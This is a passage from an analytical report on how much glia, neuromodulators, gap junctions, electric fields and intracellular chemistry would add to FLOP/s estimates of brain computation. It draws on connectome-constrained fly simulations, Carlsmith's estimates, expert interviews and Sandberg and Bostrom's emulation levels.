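The predictions also depended on the measured wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in one of 100 simulations instead of all of them. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model also predicted that only the first group would activate this neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

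One of the errors probably comes from a missing neuromodulator. Flies need a cell type called Usnea to start feeding, but the model predicted that silencing it would make no difference. When Shiu and colleagues reduced an enzyme that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Other errors involved inhibitory neurons, which can't have any effect in a model whose other neurons are already silent.

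### Training the numbers that a wiring map lacks

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled 64 cell types that help the fly detect motion. They knew the wiring but not how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong its synapses are, which left 734 unknown parameters in a network of 45,669 neurons. The team trained 50 versions of the network to detect motion in videos, without using recordings from neurons.

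The researchers then compared the ten best versions with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. They also identified the first neurons in the pathway that respond to the direction of motion. With random parameters instead of trained ones, the network still predicted light or dark preferences well but predicted responses to direction poorly.

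This model leaves out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, but training may have partly compensated for their absence. For example, if a neuromodulator normally makes one type of neuron respond faster, training could give those neurons the faster response even though the model doesn't include the neuromodulator. The model would then work only while the neuromodulator stayed at its usual level.

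### The fly model in a body

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended Shiu's approach to 172,433 cells in the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. They kept all of Shiu's numbers, including the 0.275 millivolts, which Shiu's team had chosen so that sugar would activate MN9. The connectome included 6,281 glia, which the researchers left in the network and treated as neurons. These glia fired almost no spikes, so the model provides no evidence about what glia do.

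The team connected the network to a simulated body and placed it in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odor sources. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers rewired the network at random but kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18%.

The wiring contributed less to finding the odor sources than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote a rule that calculated each turn from the difference in odor between the fly's left and right sides. The network supplied one number to this rule, for how attractive the odor was. In a simpler arena with three sources, rewired flies reached an average of 0.10 sources, but they reached 2.55 when the researchers fixed this number close to its normal value.

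The team also tested 15 pathways with known functions outside the body, and seven met the criteria set in advance. Several of the model's failures had identifiable causes:

| Simulated fly | Real fly | Likely missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron that triggers escape did not activate the motor neuron for take-off | It does | Gap junctions between the two neurons |
| Steering neurons turned the fly away from their own side | They turn it toward their own side | Ongoing activity that these neurons can suppress |
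| An odor activated 68% of Kenyon cells, which help store odor memories | 5 to 10% respond | Electrical synapses, which the model replaces with strong chemical ones |

For the escape pathway, the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 chemical synapses on each side, and the motor neuron then responded. For the odor pathway, they reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, which lowered the typical share of active Kenyon cells to 6.8%. The odor pathway failure involves none of the signals that synapse-counting estimates leave out, so a wiring-based model's failure is not necessarily evidence that it needs glia or neuromodulators.

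### Changes of state and learning

Shiu's simulated fly is always in the same internal state. In real flies, hunger acts mainly on the neurons that sense sugar, and thirst adjusts those that sense water. The model can't show a fly losing interest in sugar after a meal unless a researcher turns down the sugar signal by hand. The neuron DNp09 can make a real fly run or freeze, depending on the fly's state. In Minnick's model, activating DNp09 reduced the drive to the legs when the network had background activity, which resembles freezing but not running.

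A model with fixed synapses can't form lasting memories. Minnick and colleagues therefore added a signal that simulates dopamine by weakening certain outputs of the Kenyon cells. All 20 simulated flies reached an odor source before training, but none did after the team paired the odor with this signal.

However, the flies avoided the odor just as much when they received the signal without it, because most of the Kenyon cells were active all the time. This meant they hadn't learned anything specific to the odor. After the researchers weakened the overactive class of synapse, all 20 flies that received only the signal still went to the odor, while none of the 20 trained with both did. Learning in this model needed both realistic Kenyon cell activity and a substitute for dopamine. The substitute was simple, but the researchers chose when to deliver it, whereas in a real fly the timing depends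 on the activity of dopamine neurons.

### Other animals and the missing data

Leaving out neuropeptides creates a particularly large gap in worm models, because the worm's neurons have so many peptide links. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounted for neuropeptides. They describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 neurons in a simulated body that reproduces the zigzag path worms take toward a chemical. It does include gap junctions, and removing either these or the synapses disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) also models the worm's nervous system together with its body.

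In 2025, Immer and colleagues trained a network on about 1.4 hours of calcium recordings covering most of one larval zebrafish's brain. The network predicts later activity from earlier activity, without separate variables for neurons, glia or neuromodulators. Glia and neuromodulators may still have influenced the recordings, so the network's successful predictions can't show that their signals are unnecessary.

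Some researchers do model neuromodulators. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* (Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) covers those that reach the developing rat's neocortex. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) mentions a spiking model of an entire human cortical hemisphere, but warns that the size of such models and the computing power they need make it hard to explore different parameters. This also makes it harder to find out which omissions matter.

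Researchers often leave signals out because they lack the data to include them, not because they have shown that the signals are unimportant. Zebrafish have more than 100 neuropeptides, and researchers don't yet have sensors for most of them. Datasets that combine the wiring and activity of the same animal are extremely rare. Even predicting activity alone takes a lot of data. One group used recordings from 284 worms to predict worm activity about 20 steps ahead. Zanichelli's team estimates that predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

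More wiring maps won't fill all of these gaps. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes* that a map shows one brain at one moment and doesn't record what state neuromodulators had put that brain in.

### What artificial networks show

Artificial neural networks leave out much more. Standard ones have no glia, peptides or electric fields, and most have no spikes. Yet large language models can write computer programs and translate between languages, and other networks can recognize objects in photographs, so these abilities don't require the brain's chemistry.

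A network that leaves these signals out may get the right results in a different way than the brain does. This happened among Lappalainen's 50 trained networks, even though they all had the same wiring. In the fly, neurons called T4c respond to upward motion. One group of the networks reproduced this, while in another group the same neurons preferred downward motion. The second group's average error on the motion task was less than half a percent higher, so it would have been hard to tell from performance alone which group worked like a fly.

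Artificial networks also train on far more data than a person encounters. Large language models typically learn from trillions of words. A person who heard 20,000 words a day would need about 137,000 years to hear one trillion. The success of these networks therefore doesn't show that glia or neuromodulators are unnecessary for learning from few examples.

In addition, engineers build in some functions that neuromodulators may perform in the brain. When a network trains, a number called the learning rate scales the change to every weight:

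Change in weight = −learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the network's error would change if the weight increased slightly. Engineers often lower the learning rate during training, so that early examples change the network a lot and later ones only refine it. Dopamine can similarly affect how much many synapses change, but it responds to events, whereas a learning-rate schedule is usually set in advance.

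Many training programs also store an optimizer state, which consists of slowly changing averages of each weight's past gradients. Because every weight has its own averages, they resemble the hidden variables in Benna and Fusi's model of a synapse more than they resemble a neuromodulator. Transformers also use ordinary arithmetic to perform the division that Kozachkov's attention model assigns to an astrocyte. The success of artificial networks is good evidence that a system can work without the brain's particular chemicals and cells, but much weaker evidence that it can work without their functions.

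### Copying a brain or matching its abilities

Whether a simulation can omit a signal also depends on its purpose. Zanichelli's team distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also has to reproduce their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it was missing.

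To copy a particular animal, researchers need the details that distinguish it from others. Even in worms of the same age, 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between individuals. Kyllmann and Keesey suggest that differences in glia and other non-synaptic features may help explain why animals with similar wiring behave differently. A copy without these features might behave like a typical member of the species rather than that individual.

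Some Purkinje cells seem to store a time interval. If a ferret's memory of when to blink depends on a molecule inside these cells, a copy of its synapses alone would lose the memory. Researchers would also have to read the interval from the molecule or measure it in the living animal. But a machine that only had to learn to blink at the right time could track the interval with an ordinary clock.

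Estimates like Carlsmith's are about matching what brains can do, so a model can lose one animal's memories as long as it can form memories equally well. But replacing a biological signal with something else doesn't necessarily reduce computation, since the replacement could take more operations than simulating the signal directly.

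## Why a signal can matter without needing much computation

A simulation might fail completely without a neuromodulator, yet need very few operations to include it. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made this point to Carlsmith in an interview summarized in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*. Zador thinks neuromodulation is the brain's main form of global signaling and may be very important to how a model works. But he expects it to add little computation, because one signal sent to many cells takes fewer bits to specify than a separate signal for each cell.

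### One modulator level for 10,000 neurons

Suppose 10,000 neurons have 10,000 synapses each, or 1e8 in total. If each synapse receives one spike per second and each spike takes 1 FLOP, the synapses take 1e8 FLOP/s.

A neuromodulator might also spread through the group and change how easily every neuron fires. The simulation stores the modulator's level as one number and multiplies each neuron's usual firing threshold by that number once per second. This takes 10,000 multiplications per second, or 1e4 FLOP/s, which adds 0.01% to the computation for the synapses.

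A high enough level would silence the whole group, so the modulator can change everything these neurons do. The simulation also has to calculate this level. If 1,000 neurons elsewhere release the modulator and each fires once per second, adding up their spikes takes about 1,000 more operations per second.

How little computation a signal needs depends partly on where the simulation applies it. A real modulator might weaken every synapse, and changing 1e8 weights once per second would take as many operations as simulating the spikes. But if a model neuron only adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, doubling the threshold takes one operation and has the same effect as halving all the neuron's weights.

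### Speed, precision, number and relevance

In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith compares other signals with standard neuron signaling in four ways, which he treats as rules of thumb.

He starts with speed. Other things being equal, he expects slow parts to do less complicated processing per second, just as a computer made of slow parts is less powerful. But a signal can be slow to start, arrive or take effect, and none of these delays determines how often cells send it.

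The second consideration is spatial precision. A signal that affects a whole group of cells needs fewer separate values than one aimed at individual cells.

The third is number or frequency, since rarer signals usually need fewer operations. But a rare signal can still need many operations if a simulation has to update it often. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Carlsmith that a gap junction can be modeled as a connection that updates at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, it would update 1,000 times as often as a chemical synapse that receives one spike per second. Gap junctions would then have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to take no more computation.

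Carlsmith's last consideration is the evidence that a signal matters to the tasks a brain performs. This bears on whether to include the signal at all, and says little about how many operations it would take. His ratings were roughly as follows:

| Signal | Speed | Spatial precision | Number or frequency | Evidence of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators and other diffusing chemicals | Slow | Low | Very common, though some releases are rare | Strong |
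| Glia | About 100 milliseconds to many seconds | Sometimes a single synapse | About one cell per neuron | Moderate |
| Electrical synapses | Under a millisecond | Two cells | Probably rarer than chemical synapses | Some |
| Electric fields | Unclear | Low | Unclear | Weak |
| Blood flow | Hundreds of milliseconds | Low | Unclear | Weak |

Blood flow is in the table because Christopher Moore and Rosa Cao proposed in 2008 that it might help process information, for example by delivering nitric oxide or changing the brain's temperature. Even if they are right, blood flow seems to act on areas the size of a cortical column, which contains thousands of neurons, so a simulation could represent it with relatively few values.

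The rating for glia dates from 2020. Later experiments on norepinephrine in mice and zebrafish strengthen the case that astrocytes matter, but the pathway they revealed is slow and widespread, so it does little to raise the expected amount of computation.

Carlsmith's conclusion that these signals add little rests less on the four considerations than on his impression that most computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary. He concedes that this view may come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments. Zador told Open Philanthropy that his views on such questions came mainly from gut feeling and scientific taste. The experts' agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence, and the argument is more convincing where one can calculate how much computation a signal needs.

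### When slow and fast processes interact

The example treats the modulator as constant for a second at a time. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), Eve Marder, who studies the crab's stomach circuit, objects to separating fast and slow processes this way. She says the separation became popular partly because experiments have to fit into a set period, such as two hours or two days, and because early computers couldn't simulate long periods in tiny steps. In the brain, fast activity alters slow processes, which in turn change what the fast ones can do.

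Marder accepts that holding the slow processes constant works to some extent, but only if the network stays the same for a while, and on slow timescales it never quite does. She worries most about transitions, such as when an animal has to speed up from a walk to a run without falling over. If a neuron has eight types of ion channel and a model represents them with only three, the model may jump abruptly between kinds of behavior where the real neuron would change smoothly.

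A simulation can avoid much of this problem by updating the slow process more often. Suppose the modulator's level changes by 2% per second. With one update per second, the stored level can be about 2% out of date. Ten updates per second reduce this to about 0.2%, and the modulator then adds 0.1% to the computation instead of 0.01%. Even updating every neuron's threshold each millisecond would take 1e7 FLOP/s, or 10% of what the synapses take. Recent spikes could affect the level at each update, so spiking and the modulator would still influence each other.

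Small errors matter more when a circuit is close to switching rhythms, so the simulation might need finer steps around those moments. It might also need all eight channel types, which would take perhaps two or three times as many operations as modeling only three. Both increases come from modeling the neuron's fast behavior in more detail, and they would be about the same no matter how slowly the modulator changed.

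Marder also points out that a modulator travels farther when neurons release more of it, so using one concentration for the whole group may be wrong. The simulation could instead track the concentration at 100 points. Updating each point ten times per second, with ten operations per update, would take another 1e4 FLOP/s.

Her objection is stronger for slow processes inside individual synapses, because the group has 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons and a simulation might have to update a separate value for each synapse.

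### Many slow signals at once

A single modulator may need little computation, but the cortex has dozens. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020), Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said it was hard to rule out that slow processes such as neuropeptide signaling are so numerous, and interact in such complicated ways, that they need a lot of computation anyway.

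Smith's team found 37 matching pairs of peptide and receptor in the mouse cortex. Suppose each pair affects all 10,000 neurons in the example, and a simulation needs one operation per neuron per second for each effect. If the pairs also have special effects in combination, the number of operations rises quickly:

| Effects the simulation includes | Number of effects | FLOP/s | Compared with the synapses |
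|---|---|---|---|
| Each signal separately | 37 | 3.7e5 | 0.4% |
| Every combination of two | 666 | 6.7e6 | 7% |
| Every combination of three | 7,770 | 7.8e7 | 78% |
| Every combination of four | 66,045 | 6.6e8 | 660% |

Slow signals could therefore require a lot of computation if enough combinations of them had effects that a simulation couldn't calculate from the effects of each signal alone. This seems unlikely for most peptides, because their receptors act mainly through cyclic AMP and calcium. A simulation could first add up all the influences on the levels of these two chemicals, then calculate how those levels affect the neuron. This would reduce the computation less if the level of the same chemical differed between branches of a neuron.

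Having many possible states doesn't by itself require many operations. If each of the 37 signals were either present or absent, there would be about 137 billion combinations. A 37-digit binary number has just as many possible values, and an ordinary processor can add two such numbers in one step.

Marblestone thinks extra computation is more likely to come from how a synapse responds to each spike. That response might depend on nearby modulators, the synapse's recent activity and the concentrations of different ions, so that the synapse behaves like a small machine with dozens of states. Some of this fast computation could serve a slow process, for example by setting a tag that affects learning much later. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. He would find thousands of FLOP very strange, since a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random.

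### A simple signal can take a lot of work to produce

Zador's point about bits concerns the information needed to send a signal, and doesn't limit the work needed to determine what to send, as Carlsmith's example of factoring a large number shows. Slow signals could each involve more work, because a cell that sends one signal per minute has a whole minute to prepare it. An astrocyte might combine thousands of local calcium events before releasing anything, and simulating only the release would leave out that work.

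In many cases, though, neurons do the computation behind the signal, and an estimate based on counting synapses already includes it. Dopamine, for example, partly reflects whether a reward was better than expected. Working out what to expect may take a large network, but if that network uses ordinary spikes and synapses, adding its computation under dopamine would count it twice.

For work done elsewhere, we have to estimate the hidden steps directly. Suppose an astrocyte has a separate calcium event at each of 100,000 synapses every ten seconds, and each event takes ten operations to simulate. Simulating the astrocyte then takes 1e5 FLOP/s, as much as simulating the same synapses at one spike per second and 1 FLOP per spike. Counting only the astrocyte's output would miss nearly all of this computation.

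The objection is right that a simple output doesn't prove that little computation went into it, but it gives no positive reason to think that slow cells do an enormous amount of hidden computation. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith similarly says of learning that being unable to rule out a large requirement doesn't make it the best guess.

### What the brain's energy use suggests about glia

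*Glial Signaling* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that if glia did substantially more computation than neurons, they would probably use at least as much energy. Supplying the brain with energy places a heavy demand on the body, so if glia could do similar work with much less energy, one would expect them to fill most of the brain's volume, which they don't appear to do. It would also be surprising if two kinds of cell in the same brain computed with vastly different efficiency.

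Most of the brain's energy seems to go to neurons, which need it to maintain their resting voltage and send spikes. AI Impacts regards this as only mild evidence that neurons do most of the brain's processing, since glia might do most of it while neurons use a lot of energy on special kinds of communication.

Estimates of glia's share of the brain's energy use differ considerably. Carlsmith cites a 2012 study by Zhu and colleagues, which estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neurons would then account for 96% of the energy used in the gray matter of the human cortex and 68% in the white matter. However, the calculation assumes that each type of cell uses about the same amount of energy in both kinds of tissue.

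Glia account for a larger share of the brain's energy use in measurements of living brains than in an influential energy budget by David Attwell and Simon Laughlin. The budget gave glia only part of the 4% it assigned to recycling glutamate. *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+* reviews studies that used labeled carbon to follow how cells break down fuel in the human and rodent cortex. These studies consistently found that glia, almost certainly astrocytes, account for 20 to 25% of the energy metabolism that uses oxygen. The measurements seem more reliable because the budget could easily leave out something that astrocytes do. *Lactate Metabolism, Signaling, and Function in Brain Development* similarly attributes nearly 80% of the brain's energy use to neurons.

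If computation were proportional to energy use, a glial share of 20 to 25% would mean that glia do a quarter to a third as much computation as neurons, far more than the older budget implied.

Energy use can be difficult to assign to particular cells. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that astrocytes take up most of the brain's glucose, turn much of it into lactate and pass this to neurons as fuel. Measuring glucose uptake alone would therefore greatly overstate how much energy astrocytes use. Astrocytes also use energy to remove potassium from the fluid around neurons, but a simulation might not need to model this process.

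The larger problem is that energy use doesn't reliably indicate the number of operations, even in computers. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. *Neuromorphic engineering* gives a ratio of 1,000 for loading a byte from a separate memory chip. Two computers could therefore use the same energy but do very different amounts of arithmetic.

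*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites an estimate that communication between neurons takes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. If so, computation accounts for only about 3% of the energy neurons use for both. Glia, which rarely send spikes, could then do as much computation as neurons with much less energy, which seriously weakens the argument from AI Impacts.

Energy use is an even worse guide to how much computation a detailed simulation needs. A glass of water at room temperature needs no power supply, but simulating the motion of all its molecules would take an enormous number of operations. The energy evidence slightly favors the view that neurons do most of the brain's computing, but it provides almost no information about neuromodulators, because neurons release most of them.

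### When a slow signal would be expensive

The amount of computation a slow signal needs depends on how many separate values it has, how often they need updating and how complicated each update is. The table uses the same group of 10,000 neurons as before, whose synapses need 1e8 FLOP/s.

| Values to store | Updates of each value | Operations per update | Extra FLOP/s | Compared with the synapses |
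|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | Once per second | 1 | 1e4 | 0.01% |
| One per neuron | 1,000 per second | 1 | 1e7 | 10% |
| One per synapse | Once per minute | 1 | 1.7e6 | 1.7% |
| One per synapse | Once per second | 1 | 1e8 | Equal |
| One per synapse | 1,000 per second | 1 | 1e11 | 1,000 times |
| One per synapse | Once per second | 1,000 | 1e11 | 1,000 times |

The signal takes a great deal of computation only when it has a separate value at each synapse and must be updated either often or by a complicated rule. Even then, it would take only ten times as much computation as the synapses if each spike took 100 FLOP, the high end of Carlsmith's range.

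A simulation needs a separate value for each synapse only if the differences between synapses affect what the neurons do. If neurons respond only to the average of 1,000 neighboring values, the simulation can store just the average. It is therefore unlikely to need a value for every synapse to represent diffusing neuromodulators, but it might for local calcium signals in astrocytes and chemical reactions inside synapses.

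A simulation doesn't need to frequently update a value that fades at a known rate, like the tags in some learning rules. Frequent updates are necessary when a value keeps changing unpredictably and those changes affect the neurons before the next spike.

The rule must also have no simpler substitute, which is hard to judge from the mechanism. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a graphics processor that can do 1e14 FLOP/s and has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that reproducing its work takes 2e19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Counting every reaction in a cell could lead to a similar mistake.

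But researchers can't assume a simpler rule exists either. Marder told Open Philanthropy that unless researchers know what a circuit needs to do, they can't tell whether a simplification has removed something essential. She works on the crab's stomach circuit partly because its function is clear, which is rarely true of circuits deep in the brain.

### Slow signals and memory

A slow signal may increase a simulation's memory use much more than its computation. If each weight in the example takes 4 bytes, the 1e8 synapses need 400 megabytes. Adding one slow 4-byte value per synapse doubles this to 800 megabytes. Updating those values once per minute, with one operation each, adds only 1.7% to the FLOP/s. Ten such values per synapse would take 11 times the original memory but only 17% more FLOP/s.

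An estimate in FLOP/s doesn't measure how much memory the brain needs, because it assumes that the computer has enough. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that much of the brain's hardware might be used to store and look up information, which could make FLOP/s a misleading measure. The brain keeps its long-term memories in the same places where it computes, whereas an ordinary computer needs extra operations to find and update stored values.

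Moving the data could therefore be a bigger problem than the arithmetic. If every spike depended on ten slow values as well as the weight, the computer might have to fetch 11 numbers for each spike instead of one. It could avoid this if the slow values only changed the weight. The simulation would then read them once per minute, adjust the weight and use only the adjusted weight for every spike until the next update.

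## What each signal would add to a FLOP/s estimate

Published estimates that try to account for these signals range from almost no extra computation to a total of 1e43 FLOP/s. Most of that spread comes from differences in how much detail the estimates include, and little from disagreement about how important glia or neuromodulators are.

### The low estimates

Carlsmith concludes that the other signals don't meaningfully increase his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He doesn't calculate a figure for each signal, but he gives a rough limit for glia. The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons, so if a glial cell needed as many FLOP/s as a neuron, including glia would probably less than double the total. Konrad Kording told him that glia would imply a factor of two, and that the estimate was probably already wrong by many orders of magnitude.

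The weak point is the assumption that a glial cell needs no more computation than a neuron. Carlsmith himself notes that astrocytes may have more connections to other cells than neurons do. If each connection needed its own calculation, the number of cells would be a poor guide to the computation required.

AI Impacts also expects glia to increase the brain's signaling capacity only "by a small factor". Part of its evidence is an experiment on rat retinas in which calcium waves traveled between glia about a million times more slowly than spikes travel along axons. But the researchers started those waves by mechanically stimulating the cells, and a wave's speed is weak evidence of how many separate local signals an astrocyte produces.

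### Levels of detail from 1e15 to 1e43

The highest figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report on what it would take to copy a human brain into software. For increasingly detailed models, they multiply the number of things a simulation would track by the FLOP per update and the updates per second.

| What the simulation tracks | Number | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Published FLOP/s |
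|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between groups of neurons | 1e13 | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
| Connections between spiking neurons | 1e15 | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Electrical activity in small compartments of neurons | 1e15 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| Amounts of small molecules (the metabolome) | 1e18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
| Amounts of proteins as well (the proteome) | 1e19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 |
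| States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

Carlsmith says in a note that the 1e18 figure for spiking neurons seems inconsistent with the method used in the rest of the table, since 1e15 × 10 × 1,000 is 1e19. The figure for electrical activity is also doubtful. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, which comes to 1e21 FLOP/s across all compartments, but they calculate their total as if this were the amount for each tenth of a millisecond. Their appendix gives only 1.2e18 for the same number of compartments, apparently because it counts one millisecond's operations as a full second's.

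The corrected estimate of 1e19 FLOP/s for spiking neurons is high partly because the simulation updates every connection at every time step. If it updated each connection only when a spike arrived, about once per second, the same network would need 1e16 FLOP/s.

The metabolome estimate has a similar problem. It uses 10,000 updates per second for every small molecule in every compartment, however slowly the molecule's concentration changes, and 1,000 FLOP per update. With ten updates per second and 10 FLOP per update, the total would fall from 1e25 to 1e20 FLOP/s. It would still be huge because the estimate covers 100 molecules in each of 1e16 compartments.

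None of these levels is a separate estimate for glia or neuromodulators. AI Impacts notes that Sandberg and Bostrom thought a simulation could update glial calcium less often than spikes because it changes slowly. In an informal poll at the workshop behind their report, most participants seemed to think that copying a brain would require a level of detail between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Carlsmith suspects that the choice of participants strongly influenced this result.

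Adding molecular detail increases memory requirements much less than computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 8,000 terabytes for spiking neurons and 1 million terabytes for the metabolome, 125 times as much, while the FLOP/s estimate rises at least a millionfold. Researchers can still run out of memory first. Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights for his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of links between processors, not processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

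### Counting proteins as processors

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that estimates based on neurons and synapses leave out most of the brain's computing elements. He treats each protein in the brain as a small processor and puts their number at 1e17. He then supposes that a neuron releasing hormones might influence a million others, and arrives at 1e23 calculations per second.

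Carlsmith lists Thagard's estimate as 1e21, but Sandberg and Bostrom give 1e23, which matches Thagard's paper. The two reviews differ even more over Jack Tuszynski's estimate, which is based on microtubules, part of a cell's internal skeleton. Carlsmith gives 1e21, while Sandberg and Bostrom give 1e28.

Thagard also miscalculates the number of proteins. He multiplies a billion by 100 billion, which is 1e20 rather than 1e17, so his own assumptions would lead to 1e26. More importantly, neither the number of proteins nor the number of neurons influenced is a rate, so their product can't be a number of calculations per second. Thagard admits that counting every protein as a processor may not be legitimate. His paper gives good reasons to think that chemistry affects thought, but its figure is no use as an estimate of computation.

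### What the brain's energy supply allows

Energy use can help to rule out very large totals, although it is a poor guide to which cells do the most computing. The brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, was very confident that the brain would need at least ten of them to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If he is right, 2e19 FLOP/s should be enough to match the whole brain, including its glia and chemistry.

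A looser limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. The brain's energy supply allows at most 7e21 erasures per second. A FLOP isn't the same as a bit erasure, and in theory a computer can avoid erasing bits almost entirely. But several experts told Carlsmith that brains are badly suited to this because they are warm and noisy and depend on diffusion. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s.

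Thagard's 1e23 calculations per second would require 500 calculations per ATP molecule, and 1e25 would require 50,000. Simulations of that kind might take that many operations, but the brain itself is very unlikely to do that much useful computation.

Bhalla's estimate for chemistry inside neurons, 1e17 computations per second across the brain, is well within the brain's energy budget. If each computation used ten ATP molecules, together they would use 0.5% of the brain's ATP supply.

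### An estimate for each signal

The next table applies the same multiplication to each signal. The inputs are assumptions, and the totals are illustrative, not published estimates. The table omits ordinary plasticity because the baseline already allows for it.

| Signal | Number of units | Updates per second | FLOP per update | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: spikes through synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1e13 to 1e17 |
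| Neuromodulators: 100 levels at each neuron | 1e13 | 1 | 10 | 1e14 |
| Gap junctions: ten per neuron | 1e12 | 1,000 | 3 | 3e15 |
| Electric fields: calculating the field in 0.1 mm cubes | 1.5e9 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.5e14 |
| Electric fields: applying the field to each neuron | 1e11 | 1,000 | 3 | 3e14 |
| Astrocytes as whole cells | 2e10 | 10 | 100 | 2e13 |
| Astrocytes with one value at each synapse | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1 | 10 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
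| Chemistry inside neurons, from Bhalla's figure | 1e11 | 1 million | 1 | 1e17 |

The neuromodulator row gives a high estimate. Smith's team found 37 matching pairs of peptide and receptor in the mouse cortex, so tracking 100 levels allows for many other chemicals as well. Neighboring neurons would also encounter similar concentrations, so a simulation could store the 100 levels once for each 0.1 mm cube of brain instead of once for each neuron. Updating them would then take only 1.5e12 FLOP/s, plus the computation for the neurons' responses.

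The gap junction row is probably much too high. The estimate from young rats implies about three coupled pairs for each of the human cortex's 16 billion neurons. At 1,000 updates per second and 3 FLOP per update, these pairs would take about 1.4e14 FLOP/s. Other regions would add to this, but the row is based on more than 20 times as many junctions as the cortex seems to have.

For electric fields, the table treats the brain as 1.5 liters of tissue divided into cubes. The simulation calculates one field value for each cube from the currents in and around it, then uses that value to shift the voltage of every neuron inside. Applying the field takes more computation than calculating it because each cube contains about 70 neurons.

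Carlsmith thinks modeling electric fields could plausibly take a lot of computation, and cites Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion of dividing the fluid between cells into small elements. The amount of computation depends heavily on the size of these elements. Cubes 0.01 mm wide would be 1,000 times as numerous as cubes 0.1 mm wide, and calculating their fields would take 1.5e17 FLOP/s. The slow rhythms in most of the slice experiments involve large groups of neurons, so they probably don't need such small cubes. The rapid effect between Purkinje cells depends on individual neighboring cells, but a simulation could represent it with direct links between them, much like gap junctions.

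Estimates that Carlsmith considers questionable put astrocytes at 20 to 40% of glia, which would be about 17 to 34 billion cells. Ten updates per second is fast enough to follow the quickest known calcium responses, which begin after about 120 milliseconds.

Oberheim's team estimated 270,000 synapses for one human astrocyte. Multiplying that by 20 billion astrocytes would give 5.4e15 synapses, over five times the highest count in the baseline. If the baseline counts are right, the average astrocyte must have far fewer, about 5,000 to 50,000. Some astrocytes are in white matter, which has few synapses, and the cells the team measured may have been unusually large. The table therefore uses synapse counts directly.

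Bhalla's figure of 1e17 overlaps with several other rows because many of the reactions inside a neuron carry out plasticity or respond to neuromodulators. Adding it to everything else would count some of the computation twice.

### Slow signals at quiet synapses

If every synapse has its own astrocyte value, the number of synapses cancels out when one compares the astrocytes with the baseline:

Astrocytes ÷ baseline = (updates per second × FLOP per update) ÷ (spikes per second × FLOP per spike)

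With one update per second and 10 FLOP per update, the top of this fraction is 10. The bottom is 0.1 if a synapse receives one spike every ten seconds and each spike takes 1 FLOP, and 100 if it receives one spike per second and each spike takes 100 FLOP. The astrocytes could therefore need from a tenth of the baseline's computation to 100 times as much.

The baseline FLOP/s estimate depends on how often spikes arrive at a synapse, not how quickly they cross it. A synapse that receives 0.1 spikes per second gets one every ten seconds on average, and a nearby astrocyte calcium value that changes every second would need ten updates in that time. Calcium signals seem slow because people usually compare them with the milliseconds a single spike takes to cross a synapse.

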